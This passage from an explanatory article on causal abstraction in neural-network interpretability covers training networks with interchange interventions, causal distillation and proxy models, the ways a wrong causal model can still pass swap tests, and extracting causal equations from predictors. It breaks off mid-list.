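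One training step on this swap raised the weights slightly and lowered the threshold. All 32 swaps then gave the right result, and the outputs for the four ordinary inputs stayed the same. No ordinary input puts the units at 0.45 and 0.5 together, so testing on ordinary inputs could not have revealed the fault. In larger networks, each step also corrects the weights that produced the swapped state, because the error is backpropagated through the source run as well as the base run.

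If the loss reaches zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. The loss rarely reaches zero in training, so Geiger and colleagues measured how close it came on three tasks. In one task, the input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit indicated which of the other three was the answer. The training grids left out some digits in each of those three positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right, and the test measured whether the network could handle digits in positions where it hadn't seen them during training.

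| Training | Correct answers on the test | Interchange accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Swaps within the same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Ordinary, with quarters of images pasted into one another | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, plus predicting each digit from its part of the network | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The gain came from swaps between positions, which can move the network's internal state for a 2 from the bottom left to the top right, where no 2 appeared in training. Pasting images achieves nearly the same result without intervening on internal states, so most of the gain seems to come from the added information that a digit means the same thing in every position.

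Edited inputs were a poorer substitute for swaps on the task of judging how two sentences are related. After training on sentences with phrases exchanged, BERT answered perfectly, but its interchange accuracy was very low. With training on swaps, both accuracies were close to 100%, provided the researchers assigned the variable to layer 6 or later. The third task, following written commands to move around a grid, was harder. When the commands required movement in a new direction, accuracy was 0% with ordinary training, 0.3% with training on swaps, and 14.7% with training that combined swaps and predicting the variables.

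The researcher must choose the alignment map before training, and a bad choice can make the method fail. For the digit grids, choosing parts close to the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to glucose prediction for people with type 1 diabetes, also warns that different maps can give different results.

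### When the teacher is a larger network

Swaps can also be used to train one network to behave like another, without anyone writing a causal model. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) distilled a teacher, the 12-layer BERT, into students with six or three layers. In their example, the base sentence is "I ate some" followed by a hidden word, and the source sentence is about water. After the same swap in both networks, the teacher predicts "pizza" and the student predicts "salad", so training pushes the student towards "pizza".

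The loss had four equally weighted terms, which trained the student to predict hidden words, match the teacher's outputs, match its final internal states, and match its outputs under swaps. Standard distillation used only the first three. At each step, the researchers swapped the states for 30% of the words in one randomly chosen student layer, along with the matching states in the teacher. The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over 15 runs.

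| Measure | Six layers, standard | Six layers, with swaps | Three layers, standard | Three layers, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on hidden words (lower is better) | 15.69 | 13.59 | 29.51 | 24.85 |
| GLUE, a set of language tasks | 75.80 | 76.67 | 67.42 | 69.36 |
| Answering questions about a passage (F1) | 79.99 | 81.33 | 68.38 | 70.50 |
| Recognising names (F1) | 92.12 | 92.35 | 88.89 | 89.67 |

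The best six-layer student was also trained to match the teacher's final states under swaps. This brought its perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, to 13.45 and its GLUE score to 77.14.

The gains are consistent but mostly small. Wu and colleagues report that their method keeps 97% of the GLUE score of DistilBERT, an established distilled model, with 97% less training text. Standard distillation on the same reduced text keeps 95%.

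All these figures measure how well the student does its tasks, not how closely it matches the teacher under new swaps. The experiments on fidelity showed that a student can become more accurate without becoming a better copy. The student also doesn't make the teacher easier to understand, since a six-layer BERT is as hard to understand as a 12-layer one.

### Causal Proxy Models

A year later, Wu and colleagues used the same idea for explanation. A Causal Proxy Model is a student that estimates how its teacher would respond if one concept in a text were different. The teachers were four classifiers that predict star ratings for the restaurant reviews in CEBaB. Each proxy starts with the teacher's own weights and learns to match its ratings on ordinary reviews. It also trains on pairs of reviews that differ in one concept, in one of two ways:

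- **Input version.** The proxy receives the original review plus a marker with a meaning such as "make the service negative". It must output what the teacher outputs for the edited review.
- **Hidden-state version.** The proxy receives the original review, but the researchers overwrite the part of its internal state reserved for service with the state from any other review that has negative service. It must again output what the teacher outputs for the edited review.

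In the hidden-state version, the swap is the proxy's only source of information about the change, which forces it to store information about service in the reserved part. Another loss term trains the proxy so that a small network can predict each concept's label from the part reserved for that concept. In both versions, counterfactual matching has three times the weight of ordinary matching.

After training, a user no longer needs an edited review to estimate an effect. The estimate is the proxy's counterfactual output minus the teacher's output for the original review. The table compares the average error of these estimates on CEBaB, using human-written training pairs.

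| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3 edits the review | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Proxy, input version | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Proxy, hidden-state version | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The counterfactual matching term accounts for the improvement. Removing it from the hidden-state version for BERT raised the error from 0.45 to 0.79.

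The researchers also gave GPT-3 six example edits, had it rewrite each review, and ran the result through the original classifier. This more direct method did about as well, though they note that it may be too slow and expensive for some uses. Language models have improved greatly since then, so direct editing would probably compare better now.

Wu and colleagues also suggest using the proxy in place of the original classifier. Its predictions are about as good: on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each star rating equal weight, hidden-state proxies scored 0.69, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.59, against 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 for the originals. Explanations from a proxy also match its own behavior more closely than the original's. For RoBERTa, the error is 0.47 when measured against the original's actual effects and 0.37 when measured against the proxy's.

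With an error of 0.37, the proxy's output under a swap still differs clearly from its output on an edited review. Unlike Frosst and Hinton's decision tree, the replacement is another large network, and users can test the effects of only four concepts in it.

### Explanations in words

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to written explanations of classifiers that take both an image and text, such as one that flags offensive memes. The classifier encodes the input as a vector, and its final layers, called the head, turn the vector into a decision. CAuSE passes the same vector to a small language model, GPT-2, which writes an explanation. Another network converts the language model's output back into a vector, and a copy of the head must reach the classifier's decision from that vector.

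The loss is the sum of four terms. The first trains GPT-2 to imitate reference explanations. The second trains the copied head to match the original's decisions, and the third trains it to match them when 20% of the neurons are swapped. The fourth keeps the copied head's weights close to the original's. People wrote the reference explanations for two datasets. For the memes, GPT-4o wrote them and people checked them.

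To test faithfulness, the researchers altered the classifier's vector until the classifier's decision changed, then checked whether the explanation system gave the new decision. Their main score combines this agreement with how often the system produced a usable answer. CAuSE scored higher than versions without the causal terms in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset.

Adding the causal terms raised one meme classifier's score from 10.5 to 52.7, one of the largest gains. This gain is less impressive than it looks because, although usable answers rose from 6% to 50% of cases, agreement among those answers fell from 68% to 55%.

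The score also depends only on the decision, not on the reason given for it. In one example, the classifier's answer was yes when the question was whether a storm was going on in a photograph, and CAuSE generated the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this exposes a shortcut in the classifier. It may, but an explanation that cited clouds would have scored just as well. Running a colour version of the photograph through the classifier would be a better test of whether it uses that shortcut.

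The design also has a weakness. The copied head receives information derived from the scores that GPT-2 gave to every word in its vocabulary, including words it did not write, rather than the finished sentence. The head could therefore reach the right decision, even under swaps, from information that a reader never sees. In one failure, the system matched the classifier's decision that an antisemitic meme was offensive, but its explanation was that the meme promoted stereotypes about Muslims.

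Training for faithfulness usually made the explanations less like the human ones. In a small study with two raters, CAuSE explanations scored 2.79 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.09 for a version trained only on the reference explanations. The CAuSE explanations scored slightly higher for how well they justified the classifier's decision, 2.49 compared with 2.29. CAuSE also needs retraining for every new classifier or dataset.

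In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) use a similar name, "counterfactual training", for a different method. A teacher model writes explanations for wrong answers. The student learns to answer correctly when given only the question, and to give the wrong answer when also given the explanation for it. This makes the student's answers follow explanations, but the loss never compares the student and teacher under the same intervention.

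Used alone, it also produced lower accuracy than training students to answer questions and explain the right answers, by 12.7 percentage points for a small student and 6.2 points for a larger one. *Causal Distillation* (2025) trains students to imitate GPT-4's written causal explanations, again without interventions on the teacher.

### The price of counterfactual matching

Good counterfactual pairs are scarce. CEBaB has thousands of edits by people, but most datasets have none. Wu and colleagues also tried pairs of real reviews, which are easier to obtain but gave worse explanations. For BERT, the error was 0.60 to 0.63, compared with 0.45 for human edits. Some of that difference may arise because the test also uses human edits, which favours a proxy that has learned how people edit. Swapping internal states avoids the shortage because any two inputs can form a pair, but it requires either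 a causal model to supply the right outputs or access to the teacher's internals.

Training also enforces the match only for the interventions it includes. In the digit experiment, the network trained on swaps within the same position had 99.5% interchange accuracy on the training data but 16.9% on the test. A Causal Proxy Model trained on food, service, ambiance and noise has no marker or reserved part for price.

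Training a student to have a causal structure does not show that the teacher has it. In a control experiment, Wu and colleagues applied the hidden-state proxy's swaps to the same parts of the same layer in the original BERT classifier, and the error was 0.80, compared with 0.45 for the proxy. The original did not keep the four concepts in those places. The proxy can help estimate how much bad service lowers BERT's rating, but its layout does not show where or how BERT represents service.

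## Why a wrong causal model can pass the tests

Swapping internal states is a stricter test than comparing outputs, but a causal model can pass it perfectly and still be wrong about the network. Sometimes the test inputs are too alike to expose the mistake. In other cases, the search for matching internal states is flexible enough to find a match for almost any causal model.

### Two inputs that are always equal

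A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives a very small example. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.) In a version with numbers, a network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and ignores one of them:

- Unit ← X₁
- Output ← Unit

A researcher proposes a different causal model:

- Unit ← X₂
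- Output ← Unit

In all the available data, the two inputs are equal, so the network only receives (0, 0) or (1, 1). The researcher swaps the unit's value between these two cases.

| Base input | Source input | Network's output after the swap | Causal model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

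The interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the causal model uses the wrong input. The error appears only when the inputs differ. For example, given (0, 1), the causal model predicts 1 but the network outputs 0.

The post's author argued that a causal model that works only when the inputs are equal is not good enough. People study a network's workings partly to predict what it will do on new inputs, and this model would lead them to predict wrongly. One commenter suggested attaching the condition X₁ = X₂ to the causal model. The author agreed that this would make its predictions correct but would not correct its account of the mechanism. Another commenter showed that for any causal model that fits a limited set of inputs, someone can construct a network that departs from it on the next one. The author found this unsurprising and concluded that researchers should work out which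 assumptions would rule such cases out.

With a toy network, researchers can solve this by running (0, 1). With real data, they may not know which features always occur together, or may be unable to separate them. The insurer's student that relied on stained teeth went wrong for the same reason. Swapping its internal states would not have helped without applicants who had one mark but not the other.

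### Maps that can match anything

Varied inputs are not enough if the alignment map is too powerful. Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

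- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so a state always identifies its input.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The researchers consider these conditions reasonable. For example, they show that the second condition almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore numerical rounding.

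The addition task shows how such a match can arise. Suppose a network adds x, y and z, and we want to "prove" that it first computes S = y + z. The map can act as a lookup table that rewrites each state as a value of S and a label for the whole input. The base input 1, 3, 5 becomes (8, "1, 3, 5") and the source input 4, 5, 6 becomes (11, "4, 5, 6"). Replacing the base's S with the source's gives (11, "1, 3, 5"). No ordinary input produces this pair, so we are free to map it to a state that makes the network output 12, as the causal model predicts. To "prove" that S = x + y instead, we would choose a state that makes the network output 14. In both cases, the map does the calculation and the network only produces the output we chose.

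This proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues describe the guaranteed match as an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires perfect knowledge of the network. They therefore trained maps of increasing complexity to see whether training finds a suitable one in practice.

In one experiment, a small network received four items and judged whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether those two answers agreed. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network represents the separate comparisons earlier. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network represents those comparisons. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on untrained networks. One causal model, in which the network stores the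 first item, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the map still being too small.

The other main experiment used the Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The causal model has one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the causal model to Pythia models of every size, and the match was perfect when the weights were still random. The theorem does not cover the models that could not do the task, because it assumes that the network can.

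When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the maps had low accuracy, apparently because they had memorised facts about particular names. Testing on new content can therefore expose at least some spurious matches.

### What would justify a simpler map

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps followed the network's real abilities more closely than more complex maps did, and came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. This does not show that networks store variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and they point out that a test that assumes linear storage is a poor way to find out whether storage is linear. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

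The evidence on whether neural networks store causal variables linearly is mixed. In the preprint *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences using clearly non-linear representations, but they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether linear maps between brain recordings and computational models are too permissive or too restrictive. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the choice of map to the broader question of which operations on a system can count as evidence that it carries out a particular computation.

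One argument for linear maps is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives. A layer can therefore read a variable stored along a single direction, but not one that requires a huge lookup table to decode. This is a good reason to distrust very complex maps, but it doesn't justify allowing only linear ones, because several layers together can decode a variable that is stored non-linearly.

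Researchers who used probes had faced the same problem, since a powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never settled the matter. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Researchers with reason to expect that a network stores information linearly can use linear maps, and others have to trade accuracy against complexity.

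### Spurious routes through linear maps

Even a linear map can produce a match by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, called this an interpretability illusion. An invented network shows how it works. Two numbers describe the state of one layer:

- The first is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for the other, but later layers ignore it.
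- The second would change the output if it rose to 1, but it is 0 for every ordinary input.

Swapping either number alone has no effect, but swapping along the diagonal between them does. With (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the two states differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that part to the base gives (0, 1), and the output changes because the second number has risen to 1. A researcher could conclude that the diagonal stores the variable, although the network normally computes its answer elsewhere.

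Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in a 2024 preprint. (Atticus Geiger is also an author of the paper they were answering.) *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports their argument that a real representation need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. Moving a state along an ignored direction therefore does not prove that a swap is spurious.

*Parasite Features*, itself a preprint, describes a broader problem that survives this reply. Its opening example is a language model that chooses singular or plural verbs correctly and also happens to represent whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The absurd hypothesis is that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. To test it, a researcher would use a swap of this form:

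h_new = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) × w

As before, h_b and h_s are the states for the base and the source. The swap reads the source and base states along the direction r and changes the base state along w. If the swap exchanges one coordinate after a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, but with other linear maps they can differ.

Suppose the first number in a state is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the second is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. If r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), the swap reads gender and changes the verb.

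| Base | Source | State after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man", (−1, −1) | "The woman", (1, −1) | (1, 1) | Plural |
| "The woman", (1, −1) | "The man", (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) | Singular |

Both swaps have the effect the hypothesis predicts, even though the model never uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". An ordinary run would refute this hypothesis, because the model outputs "the woman is". Such swaps are more misleading when the false causal model also predicts the ordinary outputs correctly.

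Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever some direction r separates two groups of inputs, another direction controls the output, and the following holds:

gap / spread > (M + t) / (2d)

Along r, the groups lie on opposite sides of zero, each at least a distance d away, and spread is the largest difference within a group. Along the output direction, a state must pass a threshold t to fix the output. M is the largest distance of any ordinary state from zero, and gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and the threshold. A spurious match is therefore easy when the groups are tight and well separated.

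Rotations are safer because they cannot amplify the change. At best, a rotation could move the state for "the man" to (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. But a rotation can also succeed if the groups are far enough apart, which requires d to be greater than M + t.

The researchers made gender control the verb in Pythia-1B using maps that rotate the whole state and then stretch only two of its coordinates. When they repeated the experiment on two other models, the stretching helped in Qwen2-1.5B but did not help in GPT-2 Medium. There, rotation alone shifted the odds towards the predicted verb by a factor of about 12, as much as rotation with stretching.

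Their more realistic case is carrying in addition. A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods proposed that language models might have a variable that stores whether to carry a one, as people do when they add 27 and 64. If Llama-3.1-8B has this variable, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

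Further tests suggest that this match was spurious. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas for real subject-verb agreement the two could line up. Removing the two coordinates lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though this is not conclusive because networks can compensate for missing parts. The strongest evidence came from nine implausible causal models, in which carrying a one changes the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. All nine reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Because these models also pass, a pass for the model in which carrying adds 10 is very weak evidence for that model.

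Other researchers can use the same control by trying to match causal models they know to be false. Checking whether a swap creates unnatural states is less reliable. It can catch the original illusion, which uses a number that is always 0 in ordinary runs, but it might miss the gender example, where (1, 1) could be the state for an ordinary sentence about several women.

Llama could still have a variable for carrying, stored non-linearly. The definition of a parasite feature also requires the two directions to be causally independent, but the researchers don't define causal independence formally. They can be confident about gender and verbs because they know English grammar. In less familiar tasks, deciding whether a link is spurious may require the knowledge that researchers are trying to gain.

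### One network, several causal models

A causal model can be misleading even when the swap uses only directions that the network uses. For example, a network might store x, y and z in three neurons and add them in one step, without forming a partial sum. The table shows swaps along three directions in this network, with 1, 3, 5 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source.

| Causal model | Direction | Neurons after the swap | Output | Prediction |
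|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds x + y first | (1, 1, 0) | 3.5, 5.5, 5 | 14 | 14 |
| Adds y + z first | (0, 1, 1) | 1, 4.5, 6.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Adds x + z first | (1, 0, 1) | 3, 3, 7 | 13 | 13 |

All three causal models pass for every pair of inputs, so a researcher who tests only one of them will find that it fits perfectly. Swapping x and y separately would show that the supposed partial sum can be split into x and y. The same kind of test cast doubt on a supposed representation of entailment in the first experiments with distributed alignment search.

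*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, ICLR 2025) studies this ambiguity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarises the result as affecting both of the usual ways to explain a network. One is to propose an algorithm and look for a match in the network. The other is to isolate the part of the network that produces a behaviour, known as a circuit, and then interpret it. Several algorithms can fit the same circuit, and several circuits can fit the same algorithm.

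Several causal models can fit the same network without contradicting each other, as the two that fitted Alpaca's price comparisons did. Others are rivals, because a network can't add x + y first and also add y + z first. Interchange intervention accuracy alone does not distinguish compatible models from rival ones.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The causal hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining helps to keep claims about a network within the evidence for them.

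| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a property from the network's states (seeing) | The property and the states go together on the inputs tested | The network uses the property |
| Removing or overwriting a part changes the output (doing) | This edit has this effect, on average, for these inputs | The part represents a particular concept |
| A swap changes one answer as a causal model predicts (imagining) | The network would have given the new answer for this input if its state had been edited this way | The network would have given the new answer if the concept alone had been different |

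Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to establish than counterfactuals about a network's activations. The claim "Llama would have answered 81 if it had not carried" is justified only if the edit to Llama's activations changed whether it carried and nothing else. The alignment map is supposed to guarantee this, so the claim can't be better supported than the map is.

### What the proposed remedies secure

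Three preprints from 2026 propose ways to address different parts of the problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) deals with chance and selective reporting. Researchers often watch a score while a test runs, stop when it looks good, or concentrate on cases where they expect failures, all of which can distort the result.

Asiaee first requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions a score covers. A causal model may do well when each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped and badly when the chance is 50%, and these are separate claims. A standard formula then gives the margin of error for an average of n scores between 0 and 1:

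margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted risk that the true average lies outside the margin. For 1,000 swaps and a risk of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. This margin is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. To allow a look at the result after every swap, Asiaee divides the risk among all possible stopping points by replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²). This widens the margin after 1,000 swaps to 9.5 points but keeps it valid whenever the researcher stops. A more elaborate version, which accounts for how much the scores vary, needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in his experiments.

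Researchers can also search for failures without distorting the score if they weight the results. If a suspicious type of swap makes up 5% of the population but half of the test, each of those swaps gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each of the others gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. In tests on digit classifiers and GPT-2 Small, the method certified some high scores and showed that some apparent differences between explanation methods could be due to chance.

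These guarantees concern the score but not how to interpret it. In the puzzle with equal inputs, the wrong causal model has a true score of 100%, and more testing would only increase certainty about that score.

A different weakness arises because methods that learn features from a network often store one concept in a block of several numbers, and training twice can give different numbers within the block. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that an intervention on the whole block keeps its meaning if the two versions differ only by invertible changes within blocks and by moving numbers to new positions, as long as the researcher tracks which numbers belong to which concept. Any other kind of change breaks at least one causal model that could be built on those blocks, though it may leave a particular model intact.

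Their example of a harmful change has two concepts, each with the value 0 or 1 and each stored in its own number. The change keeps the second number but replaces the first with 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. No information is lost, but reading the first concept now requires both numbers. Setting that concept to 0 means copying the second number into the first, so the required edit depends on the second number. An invertible map can therefore preserve all the information in a state without keeping each concept in its own part.

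In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between separately trained models, and the interventions had approximately the intended effects. The theorem assumes that the causal model was right for the original blocks, so it can be used to transfer a good explanation to a new representation but not to identify one.

Sun and Toneva avoid having to name the algorithm at all. They ask whether two networks use the same one, which would let researchers study a small network and apply the findings to a large one. Their procedure makes variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, on the assumption that this leaves the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether each network's internal states are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the other network:

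score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

In each of n rounds, the procedure makes one such comparison for each network, and s counts how often the network's own variant is at least as similar. If both networks use the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time, giving a score near 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

To test the procedure, Sun and Toneva built networks that use different algorithms to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, while the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies of their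 circuits. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they could not explain why.

The procedure still relies on some of the choices it is meant to avoid. It measures similarity by how well a linear function maps one network's states to the other's, and for trained language models it needs a circuit that specifies which parts are safe to alter. If several circuits fit the same behaviour, the score may depend on which one the researcher chose.

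## From a predictor to a causal explanation of the world

A causal model can describe a network correctly and still be wrong about the world. For example, a perfect account of how the insurer's predictor works would be wrong as an account of what causes cancer. Scientists still have a reason to look inside accurate predictors, because some of the regularities these networks have learned from their data may reflect causes that nobody has yet described.

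### Extracted equations as candidates

In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* (2023), the philosopher Stefan Buijsman defends a cautious version of this hope. He considers methods that match a small causal model to a network's internal states. The variables in such a model can stand for physical quantities, such as temperature or the amount of sea ice, so researchers can treat the model's equations as a hypothesis about the climate as well as a description of the network. Graphs like those that Sani and colleagues learned from a classifier's outputs can suggest hypotheses in the same way.

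Buijsman expects most of these hypotheses to need correction. His main example is a model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, which predicted the risk of death for patients arriving at hospital with pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The hospital had sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the model had learned from their outcomes after that treatment. A causal model extracted from this predictor would make asthma look protective.

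He calls the level of care a confounder, meaning a common cause of the input and the outcome. But asthma led to the intensive care, so the care is really a mediator, a step on the path from asthma to survival. Some invented death rates show why this matters:

| | Ordinary care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 15% | 5% |
| No asthma | 10% | 3% |

Suppose everyone with asthma gets intensive care and nobody else does, and the records show death rates of 5% with asthma and 10% without. In this hospital, asthma lowers the risk of death as a total effect, which includes the extra care it brings, but not if care is held fixed. If the hospital trusted the prediction and moved asthma patients to ordinary wards, 15% of them would die. Nobody could work out that figure from the records alone, because they include no asthma patients who received ordinary care.

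Colliders, which are variables that two others both affect, cause a different error. Suppose two unrelated diseases each occur in 10% of people, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and no one else. Among its patients, 10% of those with the first disease also have the second, compared with all of those without the first. A predictor trained on these patients would correctly treat the first disease as strong evidence against the second. Equations extracted from it would suggest that the first disease prevents the second.

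Buijsman also mentions a climate network that violated conservation of energy, especially outside the range of its training data. Equations extracted faithfully from that network would have the same fault. Adding more inputs may reduce such problems, but he doubts that it can remove them, because a purely predictive model doesn't represent how its inputs affect one another. He concludes that extracted equations are a starting point, which researchers have to refine through interventions.

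### Evidence linking a model to the world

Sullivan (2019), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to learning from a network is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

She begins with a transparent model, Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two types of piece occupy a checkerboard, and a piece moves whenever fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type, until the board is segregated. The simulation shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that real neighbourhoods became segregated this way. It began to explain real segregation only many years later, when studies found limited evidence that such preferences affect where people live.

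Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** One network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to melanoma, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Because its training images showed mostly white skin, this applies only to some patients.
- **Disease prediction.** Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 people, predicted a range of diseases more accurately than competing models but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its designers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about a patient. The network may therefore partly track doctors' decisions to order tests instead of the causes of disease.
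- **Sexual orientation.** A third network guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its designers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have no connection to those hormones.

The comparison shows that opacity alone does not determine how much people can learn from a network. Sullivan accepts that they still need some idea of what the network uses, and suggests saliency maps for detecting when it relies on a proxy, such as the snow behind a wolf. Some of those maps hardly change when researchers randomise a network's weights, so they can be unreliable for this.

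Sullivan holds that a model keeps its explanatory role once evidence has established its link to the phenomenon. Buijsman agrees with published criticisms of this view and raises a further problem using PkANN. This network reproduces physical simulations of how matter is distributed through the universe, with errors below 1% and much less computation. PkANN is very closely linked to established physics, but the physics in the simulations explains the distribution, while PkANN only calculates it faster. Sullivan's view is more plausible for a network that detects skin cancer, which might pick up a visual pattern that doctors have missed, but somebody would still have to identify the pattern before it could explain anything.

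### Distilling a network into equations

In physics, researchers have sometimes extracted the right explanation from a predictor. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) distilled graph networks, which process objects and the connections between them, into formulas. For each pair of particles, one small network produces a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second small network predicts the particle's acceleration from the total. Newtonian mechanics has the same form, since forces between pairs of particles add up and the total determines the acceleration.

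The method has four steps:

1. Train the graph network on simulated particles, while limiting how much information the messages can carry.
2. Record the most important part of the message for many pairs of particles.
3. Use symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas that rewards both accuracy and simplicity, to find a formula for that part. Do the same for the other small network.
4. Replace the small networks with the formulas and refit the constants to the data.

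Searching for each formula separately makes the task feasible. If each of the two small networks has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search has to cover 10¹⁸ combinations, while separate searches cover two billion candidates in total.

The simulations contained four or eight particles and used six kinds of force. Cranmer and colleagues tested whether the messages represented forces by measuring how much of the messages' variation a linear combination of the true force components could explain. They allowed linear combinations because a network can store a force in rotated coordinates and still use it correctly. These are some of the results for the two-dimensional simulations, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

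| Force | 100 numbers per message | Two numbers per message | 100 numbers, with a penalty on large values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity-like, 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

All three networks learned the same task, but the most prominent parts of the unrestricted network's messages had almost no relation to the forces. Restricting message size made the forces readable, though for electric charges only one of the two restrictions worked. The researchers recovered known force laws from networks with compact messages.

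They then applied the method to a simulation of dark matter, where nobody knew the right formula. The network predicted how concentrated the dark matter was in one clump, or halo, from the properties of its neighbours. The resulting formula uses the masses of nearby structures, and it predicted unfamiliar kinds of data better than the network it came from. This is some evidence that it captured a more stable pattern than the network did. But the formula is not yet a causal law, because the data described halos at a single moment, and both the neighbouring masses and the concentration could result from earlier conditions.

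### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

A network without this built-in structure did much worse. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer received the positions of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

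Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, but Newton's laws apply to problems far beyond orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had made the same advance. They reasoned that a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on masses, relative positions and relative velocities when it learns a new task from a few examples. Their test, called an inductive bias probe, has three steps:

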